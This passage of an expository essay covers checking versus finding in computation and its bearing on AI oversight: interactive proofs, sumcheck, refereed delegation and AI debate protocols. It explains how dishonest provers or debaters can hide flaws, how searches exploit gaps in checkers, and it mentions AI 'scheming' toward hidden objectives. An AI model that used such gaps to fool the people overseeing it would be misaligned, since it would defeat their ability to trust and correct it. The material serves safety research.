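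| An equilibrium of a two-player game with n options each | The equilibrium itself | About 2n² multiplications | Exponential; PPAD-complete |
| "This equilibrium is the best" or "the only one" | No short one known in general | No known check that is always fast | Exponential |

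## Is checking always easier than finding?

People who discuss delegating work to AI systems often rely on the slogan "verification is easier than generation". John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), objects to it in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He argues that the intuition comes from thinking about problems in NP, which is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The slogan therefore amounts to the much less impressive claim that checking is easier than finding for problems where checking is easy.

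Checking can be harder than finding. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

The writer needs only one program and can choose an easy one, while the verifier has to handle every program that anyone might submit. A commenter on the post gives the everyday example of making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can do this by making a twelve-inch pile, but judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches requires precise instruments and a decision about what "tall" means.

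Another commenter gives the example of semiprimes, the products of two primes. Generating one only takes multiplying two primes, but verifying that a given large number is a semiprime apparently requires factoring it. This is a better example than halting because the problem is decidable, and the only difficulty is the amount of computation required. However, the generator has the two primes and has not shared them. Given the primes as a certificate, the verifier can test each for primality and multiply them. Other commenters make the same complaint about the halting example, where the writer claims that a program halts but supplies no proof.

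A stronger reply is that, for a fixed yes-or-no question, verification is never harder than generation if we can choose the certificate format, because the verifier can ignore the certificate and run the prover's own algorithm. This is correct, but it describes recomputation, and it doesn't cover the semiprime example. The generator there started with the primes and multiplied them, so it never had to solve the factoring problem. An auditor who sees only the product can't repeat that multiplication.

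### Sending an answer back

The most practical reply to Wentworth is that an auditor doesn't have to decide every case. If the auditor is given a pile of 6.0000001 inches, they can ask for a taller one. If they ask for a program that halts and get one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and halts only if it finds one, they can ask for a different program. This auditor keeps soundness but gives up completeness.

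Other arguments about the halting problem use the same idea. A commenter on *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible* disputes the title, arguing that an analyser can answer "secure" for some programs, "insecure" for others, and "uncertain, please improve this" for the rest. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that although no procedure can predict what every piece of code will do, programmers can write code that is easier to verify.

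Wentworth answers that the prover may be working against the auditor. Checking gets hard when the check has to hold up against any input, and an adversary will look for answers that fool both the auditor and the auditor's tools. Asking for another answer helps only if the auditor notices that something is wrong with the first. A comment on one of his later posts gives a good example from code review. Reviewers who can't follow some code ask for an explanation and little harm is done, but it is dangerous when they misread the code and feel sure they understand it.

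Wentworth claims that writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure. His opponent in the thread accepts this for arbitrary software, but replies that a correct report of a vulnerability is easy to verify, so one AI system can search for vulnerabilities in another's code. If the auditor can't follow the report, its author can prove that the vulnerability exists by attacking the program. Both are right, because Wentworth's point concerns the universal claim that a program has no vulnerabilities, while his opponent's concerns the existential claim that it has one, for which the attack is a certificate. As a third commenter points out, fixing one reported vulnerability after another never gives the auditor reason to believe that none are left.

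They also disagree about whether some flaws are unrecognisable even when someone points them out. The opponent had looked at entries from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could quickly recognise the trick once shown it. Wentworth replies that unrecognisable flaws would go unnoticed, so failing to see any is weak evidence that none exist. He adds that juries are unreliable, which suggests that ordinary people often can't tell when one lawyer has correctly exposed another's mistake. The jury example is weak because, as another commenter says, jurors may misunderstand or ignore the legal criteria. The first point is stronger, but researchers can test it by looking for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred, in fields like software where running the program eventually shows whether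 the flaw is real.

### Wentworth and Christiano

Wentworth later guessed that his views on AI differ from those of Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, mainly on how easy it is to verify work. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he writes that Christiano expects AI to go well mostly because people will delegate alignment research to AI systems. That expectation makes sense if people can generally verify the research, but Wentworth thinks they can't. He says that if he researched a random object in his house in depth, he would usually find that it was bad in ways he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to do better, and he expects delegated alignment research to have hidden faults for the same reason. He puts "approximately-zero probability" on Christiano being right about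 verification, but leaves a significant chance that outsourcing most alignment work succeeds anyway.

This is Wentworth's account, and Christiano did not reply in the thread. A commenter notes that Christiano withdrew from public discussion of AI safety after he began working for the US government, so his published writing may not reflect his current views.

Others in the thread say Wentworth has the disagreement wrong. The most precise of them separates two claims, "verification is easier than generation" and "verification is easy". A refrigerator with hidden flaws is evidence against the second claim, but it is evidence against the first only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing the flaws, and for nearly everyone it wouldn't be.

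The distinction is sound, but an auditor who delegates needs something closer to the second claim. Finding a flaw may take a hundredth of the effort of building the product and still be more than the auditor can manage. Wentworth makes a similar argument when another commenter accuses him of sliding from "some properties are hard to verify" to "all the important ones are". He replies that even one property blocks the delegation if it is both necessary for safety and hard to verify, and he suggests strategic deception as one candidate. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a plan in which developers build AI agents that can do experimental alignment work, confirm that the agents are not "scheming" (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective), and use them to build safety cases for each new generation. No number of clean tests can prove that an agent is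 not scheming, because that is a universal claim.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith says he thinks some kinds of alignment research are much easier to evaluate than others, especially those that can use experimental feedback or formal methods. Developers could automate these first and use the results to help automate the rest.

Wentworth also claims that most real-world problems lie outside NP, and gives several examples. He can't write down a test for whether a refrigerator is the best one for him by his own long-term values. If a product works only when a hundred workers all do their parts correctly, and the product fails, a worker may never learn whether their own part was to blame. A reader of a single medical paper can look for signs of bad statistics but lacks the information to tell whether the result is true.

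A commenter objects that he is using "problem" in two senses. Counting the satisfying assignments of a formula is a formal problem that researchers believe to be outside NP, and everyone knows a slow way to solve it, by trying every assignment. Nobody can describe any computation, however slow, that picks the right refrigerator. The refrigerator lacks a specification. The failed product and the medical paper lack data, and no cleverer certificate would supply it without new observations or experiments. So these cases don't show that checking costs more than finding, but they do mark out a large area where an auditor has no exact check to run. (What to do there is a separate question, which comes up later.)

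Wentworth is right that checking is not always easier than finding, although his halting example is the weakest part of his case. The example doesn't apply to an auditor who can demand a certificate and reject anything unclear, but such an auditor still can't avoid wrong answers that pass the check.

### From guessing to solving

An exact check rejects every wrong answer, so even very poor guesses are useful. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a method that solves any problem that has an exact checker, with a running time within a constant factor of the fastest program's, even if nobody knows that program. His method, called *universal search*, tries every possible program instead of every possible answer, as the naive search described earlier does.

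Each program is written as a string of bits, in a code where no program is the beginning of another. In round k, the search gives each program of length n up to k a share of 2ᵏ⁻ⁿ steps, which covers both running it on the question and checking any output. Each extra bit of length halves a program's share. Because no program is the beginning of another, the shares add up to at most 2ᵏ steps per round.

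Now suppose that some program of n bits finds a correct answer and gets it through the checker in t steps. It succeeds in the first round where 2ᵏ⁻ⁿ is at least t, and in that round 2ᵏ is less than 2 · 2ⁿ · t. All the rounds up to and including that one take fewer than 2 · 2ᵏ steps together, so the whole search takes fewer than

4 · 2ⁿ · t steps,

ignoring the overhead of switching between programs. The factor 4 · 2ⁿ depends on the program but not on the question, so for long enough questions it matters less than the difference between polynomial and exponential time. If P equals NP, Levin's search already finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time for every formula that has one, and nobody would need to know why. On an unsatisfiable formula it runs for ever, because there is nothing for the checker to accept.

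The constant factor makes the method useless in practice. For a 100-bit program, which is about as long as a thirteen-letter word, it is already about 5 × 10³⁰.

A trained model makes the same scheme affordable by guessing much better. A string of coin flips begins with a given 100-bit program with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, while a language model may put a probability of 1% on a correct answer. If samples are independent and each is correct with probability p, then at least one of N samples is correct with probability

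1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

For p = 1% and N = 300, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. With an exact checker and 300 attempts, a model that is wrong 99 times in 100 can therefore nearly always deliver a correct answer, and never a wrong one. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* makes the related point that generative AI's unreliability matters less where checking is far easier than generating.

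The 1% has to be the success rate on the particular question being asked. If a model always solves one question in a hundred and never solves the others, its average is also 1%, but taking 300 samples per question doesn't raise it. Real models fall between this case and an equal chance on every question. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues sampled a coding model repeatedly on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs where a project's own tests serve as the checker. One attempt per bug fixed 15.9% of the bugs, and 250 attempts per bug fixed 56%. If each attempt had a 15.9% chance of success on every bug, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them, so the model's chance on many of the unfixed bugs must have been tiny or zero.

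### When the checker makes mistakes

Suppose the checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts 0.1% of the wrong ones. How far an auditor can trust an accepted answer still depends on how often the model is right, as the counts for 100,000 samples show.

| | 1% of samples correct | 0.01% of samples correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all accepted | 1,000 | 10 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 99 | 100 |
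| Share of accepted answers that are right | 91% | 9% |

The checker is equally good in both columns. If a share p of the candidate answers is right, and the checker accepts a share f of the wrong ones, then the share of accepted answers that are right is p / (p + (1 − p)f). Once f is as large as p, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. So an imperfect checker fails first on the hardest questions, where p is smallest, and those are the questions people most want to use a search for.

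Taking more samples doesn't fix this. In the second column, 300 samples contain a correct answer only 3% of the time, but contain at least one accepted wrong answer about 26% of the time. A system that keeps sampling until an answer passes will eventually return one, but that answer will be wrong ten times out of eleven.

Wrong rejections do less damage than wrong acceptances. If a checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected half of the correct ones, it would need 600 samples to accept as many correct answers as it otherwise would from 300. This is a numerical example of Namjoshi and Zuck's argument for putting soundness first.

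A second checker can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If each accepts 0.1% of wrong answers, only one wrong answer in a million passes both, and the 9% in the table rises to about 99%. But running the same checker twice adds nothing, and a second checker with the same blind spot adds very little. The calculation also treats mistakes as random. LEDA's matching checker had a gap that made it accept invented edges every time, so a prover that learned to invent edges would have had a false-acceptance rate far above anything measured on ordinary answers. This is Wentworth's adversary again, and it needs no intent, because a search that keeps whatever passes will find such a gap if the gap is easier to hit than a correct answer.

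### How well do language models check?

When no exact checker exists, researchers often use a language model as a learned verifier, either the same model that produced the answer or another one. They use the term "generation-verification gap" for the difference between how often a model's samples contain a correct answer and how often the verifier selects one.

In 2025, Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried to narrow that gap with Weaver, a system that combines the scores of many weak verifiers and gives more weight to the accurate ones. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, generated the answers, and other models of that size or smaller judged them. The selected answers were right 87.7% of the time on average across reasoning and mathematics tasks, compared with 86.7% for OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained specifically for reasoning. The weaker model had often been producing the right answer already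 but lacked a way to recognise it.

Another measurement from 2025 suggests instead that checking can be harder than finding. Shiven Sinha and colleagues built REFUTE, a benchmark of incorrect programs that people submitted to programming competitions. The model has to find an input on which each program fails, and running the program on that input shows whether it does. The best systems, including o3-mini with the ability to run code, found such an input for fewer than 9% of the programs. Judging by its competition rating, o3-mini could have solved up to 48% of the same problems from scratch.

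For that model, writing a correct program was often easier than showing what was wrong with someone else's. The comparison is slightly uneven because the 48% is an estimate from ratings and the faulty programs were subtle ones. Both experiments also used models that are now well behind the best, so the percentages are out of date, but the difference between the tasks remains. A failing input is a certificate that a program is wrong. This certificate is easy to check, but someone has to find it first, so checking a program involves a search.

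This suggests getting models to produce objections that are easier to judge than the original answer. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike describes an experiment in which a language model critiques a summary and researchers test whether the critique helps people evaluate the summary.

### Verifier's law

Cheap checking also affects which skills AI systems acquire, because developers can train a model on a checker's verdicts as well as filter its answers with them. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. He lists five conditions:

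- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- a check takes at most a few seconds
- many solutions can go through the check at once
- the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely
- solutions can be ranked by how good they are, beyond pass or fail

Wei notes that checking can take as long as finding, or longer. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. He adds that preparation can make checking faster. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition problem at a glance, and a good set of test cases saves a reviewer from reading the code. In both cases somebody does the slow work once, in advance, and the auditor reuses it many times.

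"Law" is too strong a word for this. Wei's main evidence is that AI systems have solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all popular benchmarks meet the first four conditions. But benchmarks become popular partly because they are easy to score, as Wei acknowledges, so the evidence includes few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. Wentworth complained of the same selection effect.

Factoring a product of two 1000-digit primes meets the other four conditions perfectly but fails the fifth, because a wrong guess doesn't show how close it was. Wei suggests averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples to get a graded score, but if the model never succeeds, the average is zero and there is nothing to learn from.

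Wei's best example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system he describes as a very clever form of guess-and-check. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side 1. A program can quickly confirm that a proposed arrangement fits, and can rank the proposals by the size of the outer hexagon. In ordinary machine learning, such a narrow focus on one problem would count as overfitting. Wei argues that it does no harm here, because nobody needs the method to work on any other problem. As with the tour of six towns, though, the check doesn't show that the best answer found is the best possible.

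## Can a checker confirm an answer that has no short certificate?

The verifiers described so far always reach the same verdict on the same question, answer and certificate. A verifier that can draw random numbers and question the prover can also confirm many answers for which nobody knows a short certificate, if the auditor tolerates a small chance of accepting a wrong answer. Repeating the check makes that chance as small as the auditor likes.

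### Checking a matrix product

Suppose a program multiplies two n × n matrices A and B and outputs C. The schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, and the best known methods take roughly n^2.37 steps. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a check that takes only about n² steps. The auditor draws a vector r of n random bits, computes Br and then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. This takes three matrix-vector multiplications and avoids computing AB.

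Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The program outputs a C with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), but the last entry should be 50. There are four possible vectors r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fails |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fails |

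The check catches this error half the time, and it catches every other error at least as often. If AB and C differ, then D = AB − C has a non-zero entry Dᵢⱼ. Row i of Dr is a sum that includes Dᵢⱼrⱼ, where rⱼ is a random bit. Whatever the other bits are, switching rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes the sum, so at most one of the two values makes it zero. A wrong product therefore passes one check with probability at most 1/2, and twenty independent checks with probability below one in a million. A correct product always passes. For n = 1000, twenty checks take at most 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the schoolbook method.

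The program supplies no certificate here, but it must commit to C before the auditor draws r. If the program had access to r = (1, 0) beforehand, it could put any values in the second column and the check would not detect an error there.

### Program checkers

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan generalised this idea in 1989. Their *program checker* receives an input x and a program P that supposedly computes a function f, and it may run P on other inputs. If P is correct on every input, the checker almost always accepts P(x). If P(x) is wrong, the checker almost always rejects. Blum and Kannan also require the checker to take less time than P, not counting its calls to P, so that it can't recompute the answer itself.

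One example is network isomorphism. Suppose a program P outputs that two six-point networks, a hexagon and a pair of separate triangles, are not isomorphic. The checker flips a coin to pick one of the networks, relabels its points at random, and runs P to test whether the result is isomorphic to the hexagon. A correct program outputs yes if the checker relabeled the hexagon and no if it relabeled the triangles.

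Suppose P gives the same output for two networks that are isomorphic. A randomly relabelled copy looks the same whichever network it came from, so P's answer matches the hidden coin flip only half the time. Twenty rounds again bring the chance of a wrong acceptance below one in a million. This checker needs only a coin and a few questions, even though nobody knows a format that guarantees short certificates of non-isomorphism.

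As with certificates, acceptance applies only to the input x. Rejection proves that P is wrong on some input, possibly one of the extra questions rather than x.

The same questions also work with a prover that, unlike a fixed program, may remember earlier questions and adapt its answers. This kind of exchange is called an *interactive proof*. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced it in 1985, and László Babai introduced a closely related idea at the same time.

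### The sumcheck protocol

The most useful interactive proof confirms a sum that has too many terms to add up. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published it in 1990. The terms are the values of a polynomial g for every way of setting its n variables to 0 or 1, so there are 2ⁿ of them.

A small example shows all the steps. Let g(x, y) = 2x + xy + 3. When x and y are each 0 or 1, the four values are g(0, 0) = 3, g(0, 1) = 3, g(1, 0) = 5 and g(1, 1) = 6, which add up to 17. All arithmetic is modulo 101, meaning only the remainder after division by 101 counts, so there are 101 possible numbers.

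1. The prover claims that the sum is 17. It sends the polynomial 5X + 6, which should equal g(X, 0) + g(X, 1).
2. The verifier puts in X = 0 and X = 1 and gets 6 + 11 = 17, as claimed. It then draws a random number, 7, and computes 5·7 + 6 = 41.
3. The prover now has to show that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 41. It sends 7Y + 17, which should equal g(7, Y).
4. The verifier puts in Y = 0 and Y = 1 and gets 17 + 24 = 41. It draws another random number, 10, and computes 7·10 + 17 = 87.
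5. The verifier works out g(7, 10) = 14 + 70 + 3 = 87 for itself. The numbers match, so it accepts.

Each round removes one variable from the claim, until only a single value of g is left to check.

Suppose the prover claims 18 instead. The correct polynomial, 5X + 6, would fail the first test, so the prover has to send a different one whose values at 0 and 1 add to 18, such as 6X + 6. The verifier draws 7 and gets 48, although the true value is 41. The prover must now defend a second false claim, that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 48. It can send 14Y + 17, since 17 + 31 = 48. The verifier draws 10 and gets 157, which is 56 modulo 101. But g(7, 10) is 87, so the verifier rejects.

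The prover escapes detection only if the verifier draws a number where the false polynomial has the same value as the true one. Two different polynomials of degree 1 have the same value at no more than one number. For 6X + 6 and 5X + 6, that number is 0. The chance of escaping detection is therefore at most 1/101 in each round and at most 2/101, or about 2%, overall.

The verifier must also reject any polynomial whose degree is too high. For example, 5X + 7 − X¹⁰⁰ equals 7 at 0 and 11 at 1, which add up to 18. Modulo 101, X¹⁰⁰ equals 1 for every X except 0, so this polynomial agrees with 5X + 6 everywhere except at 0. A prover allowed to send it would escape detection 100 times out of 101.

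If g is a polynomial in n variables, with degree at most d in each, and arithmetic is modulo a prime p, the verifier accepts a false sum with probability at most nd/p. The verifier reads n short polynomials and evaluates g once, although the sum has 2ⁿ terms.

This can be used to check claims of unsatisfiability. If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, and replace "a and b" with ab, "not a" with 1 − a, and "a or b" with a + b − ab, the formula becomes a polynomial that equals 1 on satisfying assignments and 0 on all others. Its sum over all assignments is therefore the number of satisfying assignments. For "a or b", the sum is 3. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when the sum is 0. With n variables, the checker can work modulo a prime larger than 2ⁿ, because no nonzero count then leaves remainder 0. With 100 variables and 400 clauses, the checker accepts a false claim with probability below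 1 in 10²⁵. A fast program can translate "no round trip is shorter than 100 km" into the claim that some formula is unsatisfiable, so a prover can use the same method to show that a 100 km tour is the shortest.

### What an all-powerful prover can show

Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. PSPACE contains both NP and coNP. Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, states that these are exactly the questions whose yes answers have interactive proofs. The verifier runs in polynomial time and uses random numbers that the prover can't predict. The prover has unlimited computing power, and soundness holds even if the prover is dishonest.

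This result requires randomness. If the verifier drew no random numbers, the prover could predict every question and write out the whole conversation in advance. That transcript would be an ordinary certificate, so the class would shrink back to NP.

In 1992, Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and others proved the PCP (*probabilistically checkable proof*) theorem. For any problem in NP, a prover can rewrite an ordinary certificate as a longer proof, still of polynomial length, that a verifier can check by reading a fixed number of bits at random places, however long the proof is. The verifier always accepts a correct proof, and if the claim is false, it rejects any proof with probability above 1/2. In principle, an auditor could check even the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples this way, once somebody had rewritten it in this form.

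The theorem requires less computation from the prover than IP = PSPACE does, since a prover that already has a certificate can encode it in polynomial time. But it covers only NP, and the proof must be fixed before the verifier decides where to look, because a prover that supplied bits on request could adapt its answers to each question. Joe Kilian and Micali later solved this problem cryptographically by making the prover commit to the whole proof through a short fingerprint. Soundness then holds only against cheating provers with limited computing power. Cryptographic proofs of model inference, which a later section covers, grew out of this work.

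Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, establishes what an auditor could be convinced of in principle, but it allows the prover unlimited computing power, which no real prover has. To send its first message about a formula with 100 variables, the prover generally has to add up about 10³⁰ terms. A trained model might discover by some shortcut that the formula is unsatisfiable and still be unable to compute the messages the proof requires.

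### Delegating a computation

In 2008 Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum designed an interactive proof for "muggles", their term for provers with ordinary computing power. It lets a verifier outsource a feasible but lengthy computation. The honest prover needs only polynomial time, and the verifier's time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the input. Complexity theorists call such proofs *doubly efficient*.

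The protocol treats the computation as a circuit whose gates are arranged in layers, each adding or multiplying values from the layer below. The prover starts with a claim about the output. Any value in a layer is a sum over pairs of gates in the layer below, most of which contribute zero, so the sumcheck protocol can turn a claim about one layer into a claim about the next layer down. After the last layer, only a claim about the input remains, and the verifier can check that on its own. The verifier's work grows with the number of layers, so the protocol saves the most work when the circuit is wide and shallow and has a regular structure that can be described briefly. The protocol is sound even against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power.

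All of this requires a precise mathematical description of the computation. In the example, the verifier evaluated g at (7, 10), although the original question involved only 0 and 1. Suppose instead that g recorded a lawyer's opinion of whether a contract is fair, with 0 and 1 marking whether each of two clauses is absent or present. The lawyer could not judge a contract in which the first clause has the value 7. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem become false when a computation may consult a *black box*, which returns answers without revealing how it reaches them. Human judgement and web searches are both black boxes. One way around this problem is to add a second prover.

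### Two provers and a referee

In *refereed delegation*, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed, a client gives the same computation to two servers and assumes that at least one of them is honest. If the servers return the same result, the client accepts it. If the results differ, the client finds the first step the servers differ on and carries out only that step.

Suppose the task is to start with 2 and square it eight times modulo 101. The correct values after each step are 4, 16, 54, 88, 68, 79, 80 and 37. The first server returns 37. The second makes a mistake at step 6, gets 78 instead of 79, and returns 71. The client asks both for their value after step 4, and both give 88. It then asks about step 6, where they give 79 and 78, and step 5, where both give 68, so the dispute is about step 6. The client computes 68² = 4624 = 45·101 + 79 and accepts the first server's answer.

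Each question halves the stretch of computation in which the servers first diverge, so 30 questions are enough for a billion steps. Because each intermediate state may be an entire memory, the servers exchange short cryptographic fingerprints of the states, and the client looks only at the few pieces of data that the disputed step uses. Unlike sumcheck, this method works even if a step calls a black box, because the client can call it too.

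### Doubly-efficient debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* as a way to supervise AI systems on tasks too complex for people to judge directly. Two AI models argue about an answer, and a person judges the outcome. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, even when the problem involves black-box judgements. However, assuming unlimited debaters is as unrealistic as assuming unlimited provers.

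Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the honest debater to run in polynomial time, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. One debater, Alice, writes out a complete record of the computation, including her prediction of what a person would say at each step that needs human judgement. The other, Bob, either accepts the record or points to one step he considers wrong. The verifier checks only that step, and asks a person if the step requires it.

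They prove that this works for any computation that takes polynomial time. If the computation takes T steps and each question to a person is at most l bits long, the honest debater's time is at most proportional to T log T and the verifier's to l log T. The honest debater always wins, and the number of human judgements stays constant as T grows. This version needs *cross-examination*, in which the verifier can question separate copies of the debaters and doesn't have to read the whole record. Without cross-examination, Alice states what the memory should contain halfway through, Bob picks the half he disputes, and they repeat this until one step is left. The verifier's time is then proportional to S log T, where S is the amount of memory the computation uses.

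Judgements vary from person to person, so a further theorem treats them as random. For example, a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn must leave out studies with clear flaws. Alice predicts a 3/4 probability that a person would call a certain study flawed. If Bob objects, the verifier asks a number of people, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 3/4.

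Small errors in many such predictions could add up, so the theorem also limits how sensitive the result can be. If every judgement's probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than Kδ. The number of human judgements grows as K², so the debate saves work only if K is small compared with the square root of T. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that figure.

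*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits the verifier has to read. Suppose the computation is a circuit of about a million gates, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. His choice takes 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is about a million. The verifier reads those bits, the value Alice gave for that gate, and the gate's two inputs, which is 23 bits in total. In general, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough for a circuit with s gates.

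These theorems rest on strong assumptions. The debaters must predict human judgements accurately, and the computation must have a record that people could check from beginning to end, given enough time. The theorems also define correctness by human judgement. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) objects that a person may carry out a check incorrectly, and states its own guarantees in terms of how often that happens. A later section covers experiments with people as judges.

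### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Writing out a full record takes a lot of work. Alice and Bob would have less work if Alice broke her claim into subclaims and Bob chose one to dispute, without expanding the rest. But then Alice can exploit what Beth Barnes named the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Suppose x is a product of two very large primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Bob can run a fast primality test and be confident that she is wrong. But to win the debate, he has to pick a range that contains a factor, which would require factoring x. Both debaters know that the argument has a flaw, but neither can find it.

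*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead has Bob give each subclaim a probability of being true. Alice must then pick a subclaim and say whether his probability is too high or too low, and her reward is proportional to his error. If one of q subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob gives each a 1/q chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, where his estimate is off by only 1/q. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1/q², so obfuscation earns her almost nothing.

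Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice, but the amount grows as 2³ᵠ, so each claim can have only a few subclaims. He also defeats some correct arguments, because he can give low probabilities to many subclaims at once. An honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of subclaims can't change the conclusion much. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined as co-authors, found and fixed the error.

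The guarantee has two further weaknesses. It holds on average over many questions, so it permits errors on some, and Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both weaknesses with a simpler protocol. Bob can either show that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive to errors in her subclaims, in which case she loses, or pick a subclaim at random for further debate.

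Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support some statistical method, counting 66 in favour. If the claim is false, at most 49 really are in favour, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, about 1 in 4, of finding a false subclaim, without knowing which papers she has misrepresented. If she counted only 50 in favour, a single error could overturn the result, and Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as 1 in 50. He would instead object that the argument is too sensitive to a single error.

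Li and colleagues use linear programming for other ways of combining subclaims. Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, making the total weight, ρ, as small as possible while ensuring that every set of errors large enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He then picks one subclaim, each with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her errors have a total weight of at least 1, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. For the 66 papers, each weight is 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

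If the argument has d levels of subclaims and Alice may not exceed ρ at any level, one debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that probability is at least 1 in 64, and 300 debates catch the false claim more than 99% of the time. Each debate ends with one human judgement, whereas 99 subclaims per claim over three levels would require 970,299 judgements. Bob's best policy is to follow the rules whatever Alice does, and an honest Alice with a stable argument always wins.

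This method doesn't suit an argument where every step must be right, such as a mathematical proof. With 99 necessary steps, ρ is 99, so Bob's random choice is no better than checking steps one at a time. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better than ρᵈ with only black-box access to human judgement. That bound counts every judgement the honest Bob looks up as well as the judge's own. Doubly-efficient debate needs only a constant number of judgements from the judge because Bob goes through the entire record.

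### Returning to a single prover

Robustness to a few errors can also make the second prover unnecessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two models of equal ability, at least one of them truthful. They consider computations whose result stays the same when up to a share ε of the black-box answers changes. For these, their most efficient protocol uses one prover and on the order of 1/ε queries to the black box, however many the full computation uses. This protocol is sound only against cheaters with limited computing power, but they also give slower ones without that restriction. They suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people.

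They also cover black boxes that are low-degree polynomials, for which one query is enough. Such a box has a value at points like (7, 10), so the algebraic methods work again. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan showed in 2025 that no single-prover protocol of this kind can work for every computation. If the result depends on each of many black-box answers being right, the verifier has to check them all.

Practical tests are at an early stage. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) reports a proof of concept in which the verifier returns the prover to a saved state before each query, so that no answer can depend on earlier queries. On the largest circuits, the verifier did less work than direct evaluation, but the prover did about 60 times more. The tests also used simple majority votes, whose results a verifier could have estimated without a prover by sampling about as many items itself.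 The protocol is needed only when later questions depend on earlier answers or the circuit processes the answers further.

### When both provers make the same mistake

Two models trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes, but shared mistakes don't affect single-prover protocols. If a thousand copies of a model all gave the wrong sum, 18, in the sumcheck example, the checker would still accept each one with probability at most 2/101.

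Refereed delegation offers no protection when both servers return the same wrong result, because there is no dispute to settle and the client accepts the result. A second server that runs the same faulty program therefore adds no protection, just as a second checker adds none if it misses the same errors as the first.

Doubly-efficient debate fails in the same way. Its soundness theorem assumes that Bob follows the honest strategy, which includes objecting to any wrong step. Once the models are in use, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose to trust Alice's output unless Bob objects, without any human feedback, so a mistake that Bob shares would be accepted.

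Prover-estimator debate works better when neither Alice nor Bob can find the flaw, since Bob can win without finding it. But if Bob gives a false claim the same high probability as Alice does, she still collects her reward. The theorem guarantees only that a better strategy for Bob exists, and training might not find it.

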